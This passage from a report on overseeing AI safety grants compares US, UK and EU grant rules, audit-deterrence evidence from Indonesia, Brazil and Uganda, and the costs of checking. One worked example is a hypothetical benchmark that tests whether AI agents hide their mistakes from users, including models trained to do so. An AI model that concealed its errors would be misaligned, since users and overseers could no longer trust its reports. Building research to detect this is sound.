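The cost tests and audit threshold in the Uniform Guidance remain in force, but the Trump administration wants to change much of the rest. In Executive Order 14332 of August 2025, President Trump called for closer political oversight of grants and told agencies to require a written justification, where practicable, each time a recipient draws money. On 29 May 2026, OMB proposed rewriting the Guidance to put much of the order into effect.

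Under OMB's proposed revisions to the Uniform Guidance, political appointees would review discretionary grants before agencies awarded them. Agencies could end a grant that no longer served their priorities, or suspend it for up to 90 days. Recipients couldn't appeal a discretionary termination to the agency and would mostly have to go to court, according to Mondaq's *OMB Calls For More Agency Discretion To Terminate Awards* (2026). OMB also wants the Guidance to bind recipients directly. It now applies to them only through each agency's own rules, according to the National Law Review's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026).

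These powers have little to do with detecting misuse. An appointee who reviews a grant application judges its aims, and an agency could use discretionary termination against a charity with perfect accounts. Other parts of the proposal do concern spending. Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) lists changes to payment documents and to how recipients monitor the organisations they pass money to.

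OMB received at least 164,000 comments, many of them critical. In September Congress barred it from finalising the rule, or a similar one, until after 11 December 2026. More than 100 organisations have since complained that agencies including NASA and the Department of Energy are trying to copy parts of the rule into their own policies, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). AIBS, a biologists' organisation that opposes the rule, reports in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that the National Science Foundation, which helps to run the AI Forge programme, has instead removed from its draft policy the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal.

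OMB has asked for a temporary budget that would last until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The block on the rule would continue only if Congress renewed it too.

### Private foundations in the United States

American private foundations follow a different set of rules, in section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code. A foundation can give to an ordinary public charity without special checks. If it gives to a company or to most other organisations that are not public charities, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility". The foundation has to:

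- look into the recipient before making the grant;
- sign an agreement that limits the money to the stated purpose and requires repayment of anything spent otherwise;
- get reports at least once a year until the recipient has spent the money;
- report the grant to the tax authorities.

If a foundation gave $200,000 to an AI safety company and ignored these duties, it would owe a tax of 20%, or $40,000. The duties apply to grants of any size. If the company misused the money, the foundation would have to take reasonable steps to recover it and hold back further payments until it had assurances that the misuse would not happen again.

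However, the foundation can normally accept the recipient's reports without verifying them unless it has reason to doubt them, so a recipient could meet the requirements with convincing false reports. Section 4945 also applies only to private foundations. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company, so it could give to another company without exercising expenditure responsibility, though it could choose to make the same checks.

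### British government grants

The British government's standard for grants, GovS 015, makes a named senior official responsible for each grant scheme. Departments should normally award grants by competition, use a written agreement, check recipients in proportion to the risk, and review each grant at least once a year. Treasury rules also discourage departments from paying before the recipient needs the money. Because the level of checking depends on risk, the standard has no single threshold like the American $1 million.

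UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, relies heavily on universities' own controls. It normally pays 80% of a project's full economic cost, including a share of building and administration costs, and the university covers the rest. At the end of a grant, the university sends UKRI a final statement of spending. UKRI's assurance staff visit universities or review their records remotely, test whether the universities' controls work, and examine a sample of grants.

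If the deception researchers worked at a university, UKRI would depend on the university to notice a false time record. This is reasonable if the university has a finance department that can refuse a charge. A funder that used UKRI's light checks on a new charity whose director keeps the accounts herself would not have that protection.

### Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, pays some grants according to actual costs and others as lump sums.

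In an actual-cost grant, the charge for a researcher is

charge = (annual cost ÷ 215) × days worked on the project

The programme counts 215 working days in a year, so a researcher who costs €86,000 a year has a daily rate of €400, and 100 days on the project cost €40,000. The programme adds 25% for overheads, which brings the charge to €50,000. Each researcher and a supervisor normally sign a monthly declaration of the researcher's days on the project. An organisation that asks for €430,000 or more in actual costs must also provide an auditor's certificate, and the European Commission can audit a grant for two years after the final payment.

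The European Court of Auditors, which examines the EU's accounts, tests a sample of payments each year and estimates what share of this money the EU should not have paid under its own rules. For 2023, it estimated this error rate at 5.6% for the whole budget and 3.3% for the part that includes research, up from 2.7% for that part in 2022. It treats any rate above 2% as material.

Fraud requires deliberate deception, but an error does not. If the researcher in the example counted ten days of holiday as project days, the grant would pay €5,000 too much, including overheads. The auditors would call this an error whether she misunderstood the form or lied. Fraud can also go undetected, since a well-forged declaration can pass the test and add nothing to the error rate. Mistakes in staff costs have been a recurring problem in EU research grants, probably because the calculation takes so many steps.

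A lump-sum grant removes most of these calculations. The applicants and the Commission agree in advance on an amount for each part of the project, and the Commission pays when that part is complete. If the team spends €40,000 on work with an agreed price of €50,000, it keeps the difference. The Commission doesn't ask for time records or invoices. A dishonest team would need to falsify the work itself, for example by reporting experiments it never ran, which receipts wouldn't reveal.

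The United States already has something similar, the fixed amount award, which also lets a recipient that completes the work keep unspent money. OMB's proposal would abolish these awards, according to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). The Commission, by contrast, has been using lump sums for a growing share of its research grants. Lump sums would be easier for a small AI safety charity to administer, but only if the funder can tell whether the work is complete.

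The table compares the systems on the points that matter most to a research charity.

| System | Evidence of spending | Overheads | What brings in an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Uniform Guidance | Ledger, receipts and salary records | A negotiated rate, or up to 15% of most direct costs | $1M of federal spending in a year |
| US section 4945 | Recipient's annual reports | No fixed rate | A reason to doubt the reports |
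| UKRI | Final statement, backed by the university's records | Within the 80% of full economic cost | Selection for an assurance review |
| Horizon Europe, actual costs | Day records, accounts and receipts | 25% of most direct costs | A certificate from €430,000, or selection for audit |
| Horizon Europe, lump sum | Evidence of completed work | Included in the agreed sum | A review of the work |

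### How AI safety funders differ

Private AI safety funders have more freedom than these public bodies, and many of their grants are too small for elaborate checks. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. Manifund reports that BlueDot's Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 take five days on average to decide. In that time a funder can check an applicant's identity and speak to a referee, but can't examine several years of accounts, which new projects usually don't have.

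A grant to an individual leaves even fewer records. Suppose a researcher receives $40,000 to live on while she studies deception for six months. She can properly spend it on rent and food, so her bank statements can't show whether she did the research. To find out, the funder would have to look at the work or talk to people who saw her doing it. A private foundation that makes such grants for study or research usually needs the tax authorities to approve its selection and reporting procedures in advance.

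Fiscal sponsors can supply some of the missing controls. In one common arrangement, the project becomes part of the sponsoring charity, which employs the researchers and pays their bills, so it can refuse to pay a suspicious invoice. In another, the sponsor makes a grant to a separate group and has to rely on that group's reports, as the original donor would have. The word "sponsor" covers both arrangements, so donors should ask which one applies. Sponsors often charge 5–10% of the money they handle, which gives them a reason to keep a project they should drop.

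The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 shows how widely the field uses intermediary charities. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is the receiving charity for at least five other groups on the list. One is the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, whose $329,000 goes first to this outside charity. If the charity pays the laboratory's bills itself, the university's auditors may never see those charges.

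The Foresight Institute's 10% cap on overheads can also lead charities to misclassify costs. With $135,000 of direct costs, the American 15% rate would allow up to about $20,000 for overheads and Horizon Europe's 25% rate about $34,000, but the cap allows only $15,000. A charity that needs $25,000 has to find the other $10,000 elsewhere or will be tempted to record its director's office work as research. A checker could catch this by comparing how the charity classifies the same work on its other grants, since the federal rules require consistent treatment. But a cap that covered real overheads would remove the temptation.

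The Foresight Institute offers some support that is easier to verify than money. Through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, it provides office space and computing as well as grants, and it strongly prefers applicants who will work at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Staff who see researchers every week would probably notice if nobody was working on the project, even without time records.

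### What public registers leave out

Manifund puts proposals and donations on public project pages, so anyone can compare what an applicant promised with later updates. Another funder might notice that the applicant had asked it to pay for the same six months of work. This check costs Manifund little, but strangers can't see the applicant's bank statements and may not read the pages. Applicants also write their own updates, so a false one can stay up until somebody with inside knowledge objects.

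Registers of completed grants can have large gaps. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving's public database still lacked three of the largest commitments Coefficient had announced: the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. They total at least $240 million. The two lists that Manifund uses to track Coefficient's AI grants showed $287 million for 2026, so the missing commitments were equal to more than four-fifths of the listed total, although some of Redwood's money may belong to another year.

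The lists also change after publication. One of Coefficient's totals for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within a few weeks, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. This isn't evidence of misuse, and Coefficient had announced the missing grants elsewhere. But a project may already have funding even if a search of the lists finds none. A funder should therefore ask the applicant to list its other grants, then confirm the largest ones with the funders who made them.

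Even a complete register usually records what a funder promised or paid, not what the recipient bought. In the salary example, a public register could list both grants with the correct amounts even if the charity had charged them for a combined 120% of the researcher's time.

### The October 2026 withdrawal

In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew its grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth. It called his public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", but did not accuse him of misspending money. He had already received an advance through a Speculation Grant.

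About 40 people can approve Speculation Grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, so that applicants don't have to wait for the main round. The speed helps researchers who need to pay their rent, but it means that money can go out before the Fund has finished deciding whether to support them.

The donors could keep the unpaid part without anyone's cooperation. To get the advance back, they would have needed Wentworth or the receiving charity to return it, or a legal right to demand it. Objecting to someone's public statements gives a funder that right only if the agreement includes it. The register's 2026 list no longer includes Wentworth, so readers can't learn from it that the Fund made and withdrew a recommendation, or that he received an advance.

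Before it pays, a funder should therefore complete the checks that could change its decision, including checks of conduct if conduct matters to it. If the deception researchers can't wait, the funder could advance $25,000 for the first two months and hold the other $125,000 until it has checked the charity's board, accounts and other grants. It would then risk $25,000 instead of $150,000 on an incomplete check.

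## How much misuse does checking prevent, and at what cost?

Even a funder who finishes every check before paying has to trust the recipient afterwards. Checks after payment can recover some money, but they save much more if the prospect of being checked deters misuse.

### When misuse doesn't pay

Suppose a charity's director could divert a sum g from a grant. The funder audits her with probability p, and an audit detects the theft with probability d. If it does, she must return g and also suffers a further penalty F, such as a fine or the loss of her job. Theft doesn't pay if

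p × d × (g + F) > g

If a grantee took $20,000 and was caught, she would lose that money and pay a further penalty of $80,000. If the chance of an audit is p and an audit would catch her 80% of the time, her expected loss is p × 0.8 × $100,000, or $80,000 × p. That exceeds $20,000 only if the chance of an audit is above 25%. With a 10% chance, she would expect to lose $8,000 and gain $20,000.

The auditor's ability to detect fraud matters as much as the audit rate. If the auditor recognised only one false invoice in five, the grantee's expected loss would be $20,000 even if the funder audited everybody, so no audit rate would be high enough to deter her. If she only had to repay the money (F = 0), theft would pay unless she was certain to be caught. But if exposure would also cost her $300,000 in future earnings, an audit chance of about 8% would be enough.

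The idea comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offenders as people who weigh a gain against the likelihood and severity of punishment. Becker saw that catching people is expensive and fining them is cheap, so a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and imposing larger fines. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studied investors who must pay to find out how a project went. In Townsend's basic model, the investor pays to check only when the borrower claims to have done too badly to repay in full. Grants aren't repaid, so a funder has to choose which ones to check by other signs, such as a late report, or at random.

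The formula is better for comparing policies than for predicting theft. Most people wouldn't steal even if it paid, and few of the people who would steal could estimate p or d. The funder also has to be able to impose the penalty, and a charity with no savings can't pay $80,000. Even an enforceable penalty can't deter honest mistakes. The value of d can also change, because a director who expects an audit of her invoices can hide the theft in time records instead.

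### What happened when audits became more likely

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of p directly in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build gravel roads with public money. The projects cost $8,875 on average, and the government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of them. After the villages received their allocations but before construction began, Olken told a randomly chosen group that the agency would definitely audit them.

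To measure theft, engineers dug samples from each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The missing money was the difference between what the village reported spending and what the road should have cost. Some material is always lost during construction, so Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much.

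In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this to 19.2%, a fall of almost a third. The estimate is imprecise, and one statistical method gave a fall of less than five percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages already audited during construction did no better than the others. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did.

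Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when p was 100%. Under the formula, this suggests that d or F was low, and both probably were. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly faulty procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or missing tender documents, which rarely proved theft. Prosecutions were also rare, and the main penalty was the embarrassment of having the auditors read their findings to an open village meeting. Where the village head faced an election within two years, and so had more to lose, the missing share fell to about 6%.

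Brazil offers evidence on a much larger scale. Since 2003 its federal comptroller has used a public lottery to choose municipalities to audit, and has sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely.

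The 8% does not measure the whole programme's effect, because both groups faced the same chance of a future audit and the lottery may have deterred mayors in both. The 2016 working-paper version also found that, where a municipality had local AM radio, each audit of a neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%, presumably because mayors heard about it and revised their view of the risk. The chance of being audited averaged only 1.3% per lottery, but over a mayor's term it ranged from about 9% to 26%, depending on the state.

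The same paper describes an experiment that directly changed the chance of being audited. In May 2009 the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their chance by about 20 percentage points. The share of their purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

Past audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as forms filled in wrongly or food stored badly, as one would expect if audits work mainly by frightening people. A funder who wants fewer honest mistakes may do better to offer training or simpler rules. Avis and colleagues counted irregularities rather than measuring the money lost, so a municipality with 8% fewer corrupt acts didn't necessarily lose 8% less money.

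### Letting other people watch

Auditors are expensive, but the people a grant is meant to help might monitor how it's spent for free. In some of the Indonesian villages, Olken sent 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials didn't fall. Because materials made up most of the cost, the overall effect was small.

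Olken thinks incentives explain the difference. Labourers went to the meetings to defend their own pay, while the loss from a thinner layer of gravel was spread over the whole village. Monitoring the materials was a public good, so villagers tended to leave it to others. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads seem to have given them to people who would comment favourably on the project.

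Uganda is the best-known and most disputed case of public monitoring. In the mid-1990s the central government paid grants for school supplies through district officials, and only about a fifth of the money reached the schools. The government then began publishing the amounts in newspapers so that head teachers and parents would know what to expect. *The Power of Information*, by Reinikka and Svensson, reports that the share officials captured fell from 80% in 1995 to less than 20% in 2001. It uses each school's distance from the nearest newspaper outlet to separate the newspapers' effect from other influences.

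In *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, Hubbard (2007) accepts that publicity helped but doubts that it caused most of the increase in the share of money reaching schools. That share rose by about 60 percentage points overall, and schools with access to newspapers improved by only about 14 points more than the rest. Reinikka and Svensson once suggested that publicity explained nearly 75% of the increase, assuming that news also spread between teachers, but Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind this figure.

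In the same years, the government also moved the school money out of a general grant to districts and into separate bank accounts, foreign donors made their support conditional on better tracking, and free primary education nearly doubled enrolment. The school grant grew so much that the amount diverted, after inflation, fell by only 12%. That figure probably understates the reforms' effect, since officials might have taken far more from the larger grant without them. But "from 80% to 20%" describes only the share of the grant lost, so it is a poor guide to how much officials still took.

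In *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, Kuecken and Valfort (2015) reanalysed the data and confirmed that the campaign reduced capture. They found a rise in enrolment only with a more accurate measure that the original authors had introduced later, and they could not support the claim that pupils learned more.

Stopping one kind of misuse can also encourage another. Officials in the Indonesian villages that expected an audit gave more jobs to their relatives, and the auditors didn't examine hiring. These jobs may have replaced theft, though relatives might also have worked harder. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Combating Corruption in Uganda or Merely Displacing it* (2015) raises a similar possibility for Uganda, where government employment may have expanded as the school money became harder to take.

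### From roads to research

An engineer can check spending on a road by digging up a sample and weighing the gravel, but there is no similar test for a year of a researcher's thinking. Most of a safety charity's money goes on salaries, and its findings have no market price to compare with the cost. An audit of research is therefore probably less likely to detect misuse (a lower d) than an audit of a road, and a funder can't fix that just by auditing more often.

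Spending on computing is easier to check because cloud-computing prices are public. Officials in Indonesia overstated the quantity of materials they had bought but hardly inflated the prices, which anyone could check with another supplier. A dishonest charity is similarly more likely to invent hours of computing than to overstate the hourly rate.

Insiders are also less help in catching misuse of salaries than they were in Java. A labourer whose wages the village head had pocketed had a reason to complain, but a researcher whose salary her charity charges to the wrong grant gets paid either way and may never find out. When a fiscal sponsor holds money for an outside team, the team does have a stake, because it wants its grant. A funder can copy the useful part of the Ugandan campaign by emailing the team how much it has paid the sponsor and when.

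The foreign results are also a poor guide to how much money a check would save, because so much money was missing to begin with. An audit that removes 30% of the misuse saves about eight cents per dollar if recipients were misusing 28 cents, but only 0.6 cents if they were misusing two. But a researcher in a small field who loses her reputation may lose her career, a heavier penalty than most of the village officials faced, so a modest chance of an audit might deter her.

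### Known misuse of research grants

In March 2019 Duke University agreed to pay the US government $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data in applications and reports for 30 federal grants. The claims centred on a technician in a lung research laboratory. An audit of receipts would have done little to expose invented measurements, but a financial check still played a part, because Duke discovered the possible misconduct in 2013 after it fired the technician for embezzlement.

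A former Duke employee brought the case and received $33.75 million of the settlement. American law gives people who report fraud against the federal government a share of the money recovered, so an insider with no wages at stake still has a reason to report it. The law doesn't cover fraud against a private foundation. A private funder can provide a confidential address for complaints and protect the people who use it, but can't easily offer a reward on that scale.

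Salary charges have also led to settlements. In 2014 Columbia University agreed to pay about $9 million to settle claims that it had charged federal AIDS grants for time its staff spent on other projects. The university had time records, but the people who certified them often had no suitable way to verify them.

Audit findings can also make misuse look more common than it is. The inspector general of the US National Science Foundation, who audits its grants, repeatedly questioned salary charges because universities had billed the Foundation for more than two months of a professor's pay in a year. The Foundation often let the charges stand because its rules allowed universities to move money between budget lines.

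This evidence doesn't give a rate of misuse. Settlements mostly start with a complaint, so they don't show how many frauds went unreported or how many grants were honest. The European Court of Auditors uses samples, but its error rate doesn't separate fraud from honest mistakes. Any figure for small private grants in AI safety is a guess, including the 2% in the examples that follow.

### What checking costs

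Checking also takes up recipients' time. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and federal agencies, surveyed the leaders of federally funded projects in 2005, 2012 and 2018. On average, they estimated that meeting the projects' requirements, rather than doing active research, took 42% of their research time on these projects in the first two surveys and 44% in the third.

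These figures, often quoted as a measure of bureaucracy, include writing the proposal and the scientific reports as well as administrative work such as managing the budget and getting approval for experiments. Financial checks account for only some of the total. The figures are the researchers' own estimates, and in 2012 only about a quarter of those invited replied. Researchers who hated the paperwork may have been more likely to reply.

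If a researcher's time costs $60 an hour, a financial report that takes her ten hours costs $600. That is 0.4% of a $150,000 grant and more than 8% of a $7,200 one. The funder never sees this cost, because the researcher absorbs it by doing less research. Failed applicants also spend time on paperwork if the funder asks for documents at the start. In the grantmaking.ai round, an hour of paperwork per person would have taken 581 hours in total if every applicant had done it, but 33 if only the winners had.

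Checking a small grant costs the funder nearly as much as checking a medium-sized one, because someone still has to open the file, read the bank statement and speak to the recipient. BlueDot Impact's 1,276 grants total $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. If a proper check costs $500, checking every grant would cost $638,000, or about 7% of the money granted. At five hours per check, it would also take one person more than three years. Manifund counts 18 people on BlueDot's staff page, none with a grants title.

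BlueDot's grants range from $100 to $200,000, so a single grant can differ greatly from the average. The table compares the check's $500 cost with the money it might save, assuming that recipients would otherwise misuse 2% of a grant and that the check prevents 30% of that misuse, roughly the proportion prevented in Indonesia.

| Grant | Cost of check as a share of the grant | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
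| $1,000 | 50% | $6 |
| $7,200 | 7% | $43 |
| $150,000 | 0.3% | $900 |
| $2,000,000 | 0.03% | $12,000 |

In general, a check pays for itself on grants larger than

c ÷ (m × r)

where c is its cost, m is the share of money that recipients would misuse without it, and r is the proportion of that misuse it prevents. Here that is $500 ÷ (0.02 × 0.3), or about $83,000. For the average BlueDot grant, even a perfect check would save only $144.

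The Indonesian audits were of projects not much larger than this, and they saved more than they cost. An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by $468 per village. But the saving was that large only because more than a quarter of the money was going missing. If recipients of small AI safety grants misused money at that rate, BlueDot should check them all.

### Checking a random sample

Random checks let a funder threaten everyone while paying to examine only a few. They also show how common misuse is. As with a sample of transactions, the chance of finding at least one misused grant among n is 1 − 0.98ⁿ if recipients misuse 2% of them. For a 95% chance, n must be at least

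ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

so the funder has to check 149. (With only 1,276 grants to draw from, about 138 would do.) The checks would cost $74,500, or 0.8% of the $9.15 million, and on average would turn up three cases. This assumes that the check always recognises misuse. If it does so 80% of the time, the funder needs to examine 186.

If the funder checks a sample of 149 grants and finds nothing wrong, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of its grants involve misuse that a check would detect. It could then reasonably check fewer grants the next year.

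But such a sample may be too small to deter misuse. It gives each recipient a 12% chance of being checked, less than half the 25% needed to deter the director in the first example. At the same 80% detection rate, someone tempted to take an entire $7,200 grant would be deterred only if being caught meant a further loss of about $70,000. Someone who hopes for a career in AI safety probably has that much to lose, but someone who applied under a false name has almost nothing to lose, so no realistic audit rate would deter them.

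### A proportionate policy

A funder with many small grants and a few large ones could therefore use different checks for each.

| Grants | Check | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | Confirm identity and bank account, ask about other funding, and get a short final report | $25 each |
| A random 12% of small grants, and all above about $80,000 | Read bank records and interview the recipient | $500 each |
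| All above $1 million | Have the recipient's existing auditor test the grant's spending as well | $5,000 each |

The light check deals with false names, which random audits can't deter. The $80,000 limit and the limit for full audits both come from the break-even formula. For full audits, $5,000 ÷ 0.006 is about $830,000. A new audit costing $20,000 would break even only above $3.3 million, so it makes sense to extend one the organisation already has.

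The funder should announce the random checks in the grant agreement, because a secret audit can't deter anyone. It should also publish how many checks it carried out and what it found, removing names where the mistake was honest. Brazilian mayors seem to have learned from audits of their neighbours, and a researcher who knows someone who has been checked will take the possibility more seriously.

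For BlueDot's 1,276 grants, the light checks would cost about $32,000, and $500 checks on 149 randomly chosen grants would cost $74,500. Together that is about 1.2% of the money, compared with 7% for a $500 check on every grant. Checking all the grants above $80,000 would add to this, but Manifund doesn't say how many there are. The policy pays for itself only if it prevents recipients from misusing at least 1.2% of the money, and nobody has measured whether it would. If recipients would otherwise misuse 2% of the money and the checks prevented 30% of that, the funder would save $55,000 and spend $106,000. The funder might still think the difference worth paying, at least for a year or two, to learn its real rate of misuse.

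An obvious objection is that this policy trusts small grantees too much and checks the wrong people. Small grantees are the least likely to have an accountant or an independent board, and many have no record for a funder to look up. A large university has all three, and has more to lose if it misuses a grant.

But the sums at risk support the policy. If 2% of BlueDot's grant money were lost entirely, the loss would be about $183,000. A single grantee that misused a tenth of a $2 million grant would lose $200,000. Having accountants and a board doesn't guarantee that money is spent properly, since Duke and Columbia had both.

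The objection is stronger when one person receives many grants. Someone with five small grants from one funder has about a 46% chance that at least one will be randomly checked, so repeated theft is risky. That risk disappears if the grants come from five funders that check nothing, or if the person applies under five names. Funders could reduce this problem by sharing lists of recipients and by randomly selecting people rather than grants to check, with a higher chance of selection for anyone whose referees the funder doesn't know.

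Small grants also lead to larger ones. BlueDot introduces its seed grant recipients to bigger funders such as Coefficient Giving, which may take an earlier grant as a sign of reliability even though nobody checked how the recipient spent it. A funder should therefore do the $500 check on the old grant before making or recommending a much larger one. The check costs little compared with the larger grant, and recipients who hope to grow know from the start that someone will eventually look at their spending.

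## Can the research itself show that the money was used well?

A recipient can pass every spending check and still produce nothing of value. Accounts record what a team spent, and a researcher's salary is the same whether she spends the year finding something important or refining a test that doesn't work. A funder who wants to know what the money achieved has to evaluate the research itself.

Asking only whether the project succeeded is a poor way to do this. Suppose nine teams in ten work honestly and 40% of their projects succeed, while the tenth does almost nothing and has something to show for it only 5% of the time. Among projects that fail, the share of idle teams is

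(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 15%

A failure therefore raises the funder's suspicion only from 10% to 15%. A funder who punished every failure would mostly punish honest researchers, and researchers would learn to propose projects that can't fail. It makes more sense to look for evidence that the team did the work, whatever it found.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it misses | How a team can game it |
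|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone payments | The team delivered an agreed item on time | Whether the item was worth having | Propose easy milestones |
| Delivered code and data | The product exists and other people can run it | Who made it, and when | Submit old work as new |
| Preregistered plan | The team chose its analysis before it saw the results | Whether the plan was any good | Run the experiment first and register it afterwards |
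| Independent replication | The result doesn't depend on the original team | Whether the result matters | Offer only the experiments that are sure to work |
| Expert site review | The researchers exist and understand their project | What they do on other days | Rehearse a demonstration |
| Later assessment | Whether anyone used the work | What would have happened without the grant | Publicise weak work heavily |

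A preregistered plan describes a study in a dated register before researchers collect data, so that they can't try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, cite medicine as evidence that this matters. Medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and the share of large, publicly funded heart trials with positive results fell from 57% to 8%. Those figures come from a study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, who compared 30 trials published before 2000 with 25 published later. Galdon Clavell and Magaard go too far in calling the fall a direct measure of the earlier distortion, because treatment was changing over the same years. But the fall is large enough to suggest that many of the earlier successes depended on choosing what to report.

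Replication can mean running the team's code again, which catches mistakes and invented numbers. It can also mean rebuilding the experiment from its description, which is a harder test and costs more. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the papers left out necessary details. Repeating an AI experiment is often much cheaper because anyone can copy the code, though the developer may have withdrawn the model. A failed replication doesn't prove misuse, since the first result may have been luck or the second team may have made a mistake.

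On a site visit, an expert can ask a researcher to change one setting and predict what will happen. The answer usually shows whether the researcher built the system or just memorised a presentation. But AI safety is a small field, so the expert may well be a friend or rival of the people under review.

### A $300,000 benchmark in three milestones

Suppose a charity is awarded a $300,000 grant to spend a year building a benchmark that measures whether AI agents hide their mistakes from users. It spends $25,000 a month. The funder pays $100,000 at the start, so that the charity can pay its staff, and the rest as the charity delivers the work.

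| Milestone | Due | Evidence | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and pilot | End of month 3 | A dated plan that defines a hidden mistake and explains how the team will judge the benchmark; 100 pilot tasks; scores from two people who graded the same answers separately | $100,000 |
| Full benchmark | End of month 7 | 1,000 tasks; a list of the tasks the team dropped, with reasons; code that an outside engineer can run on a clean machine | $75,000 |
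| Results | End of month 12 | Tests of 20 models, including ten that the team trained to hide mistakes; a record of every run; the result of every analysis in the plan | $25,000 |

If each review takes a month, the first two milestone payments arrive just as the previous money runs out. The charity has to cover the twelfth month from its savings until the funder accepts the results. If the team does nothing, the funder loses $100,000 instead of $300,000.

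A team with a target of 1,000 tasks might be tempted to write 50 good ones and make 20 slightly different copies of each. The agreement should therefore require distinct tasks, and an expert should read a random sample. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one faulty task. Paying the expert for 40 hours at $150 an hour would cost $6,000, or 2% of the grant.

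The agreement also needs a rule for what happens if the benchmark doesn't work. The funder could promise to pay in full, whatever the result, on these conditions:

- The team ran the tests in its plan, or got the funder's consent to change them.
- It kept records at the time that let an outsider repeat a sample of the tests.
- It reported every planned result, good or bad.

If the benchmark classifies 11 of the 20 models correctly, it has done about as well as a coin toss. Under this rule, that is an honest negative result, and the charity gets its $25,000. If the team reports that the benchmark failed but has records for only six models, it hasn't finished the work, and the funder can withhold the payment until the team tests the other 14.

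The team should also be able to stop early. If the two graders can't agree on what counts as a hidden mistake, the pilot may show that the project is hopeless. The charity would then have $25,000 left, which the funder could let it keep to pay the staff for a month's notice. Otherwise the team would have a reason to spend nine more months, and another $200,000 of the funder's money, on a benchmark it no longer believes in.

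### What happened when Europe paid for completed work

The European Union's lump-sum research grants depend on this kind of check, because the Commission doesn't ask for receipts. *Assessment of Lump Sum Funding in Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe* (Genschel, Chicoș and colleagues, 2024) covers all 520 of these grants that had closed by May 2024. The Commission had paid 499 in full. In 13 others, the teams reported unfinished work and received less. In the remaining eight, the Commission's project officer decided that the team had completed less than it claimed, and the median cut was 11%.

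Genschel and colleagues, who work for the Commission, conclude that the method works as intended. But these figures would be much the same if officers accepted almost anything. To check whether officers are accepting poor work, other experts would have to re-examine a random sample of what they accepted, as engineers re-measured the chimneys in Gujarat. The Commission began technical reviews of completed lump-sum grants only at the end of 2024, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 02/2026* (2026). Ufuk Avrupa (2025), a Turkish information service on EU research funding, summarises an earlier report by the auditors. They found that the Commission had paid a Dutch biomedical project in full although the recipient had not reported certain budget changes. The research may still have been good despite the unreported changes.

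The evidence that lump sums reduce paperwork is better, though most of it also comes from the Commission. The Academic Cooperation Association reports an official estimate that they cut recipients' administrative costs by 14% to 30%, saving up to €63 million across the projects signed so far. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe at Midterm* (2025), a promotional factsheet, gives only the upper figure. In the survey by Genschel and colleagues, a large majority of respondents agreed that the burden had fallen. Only about one in five of those invited replied, but more than half of the respondents had been on unsuccessful bids, so the approval didn't come only from winners.

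Lump sums also avoid the mistakes in staff costs that recur in other EU research grants. The Court of Auditors found measurable errors in 26 of the 99 research payments it sampled for 2024, most of them in staff costs. But the Court warns that under a lump sum, a team could receive money for equipment in its agreed budget and never buy it.

The Court doubts that payment by results suits every project, since early-stage research is hard to tie to milestones. It had already warned in 2006 that problems arise when a team finishes only part of the work or replaces it with something else. Both are normal in exploratory AI safety research. For such a project, a milestone could be a dated account of what the team tried, what it learned and what it will try next. An expert can judge whether the account reflects three months of serious work without expecting a discovery by a particular date.

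### What computing records can show

A cloud provider's invoices and job logs show how much computing an account used and when, but not which research question it was used for. A job that trains a model to hide mistakes for a safety test may look the same in the log as a job run for a commercial customer. Tying credits to one account doesn't show what the computing was for either.

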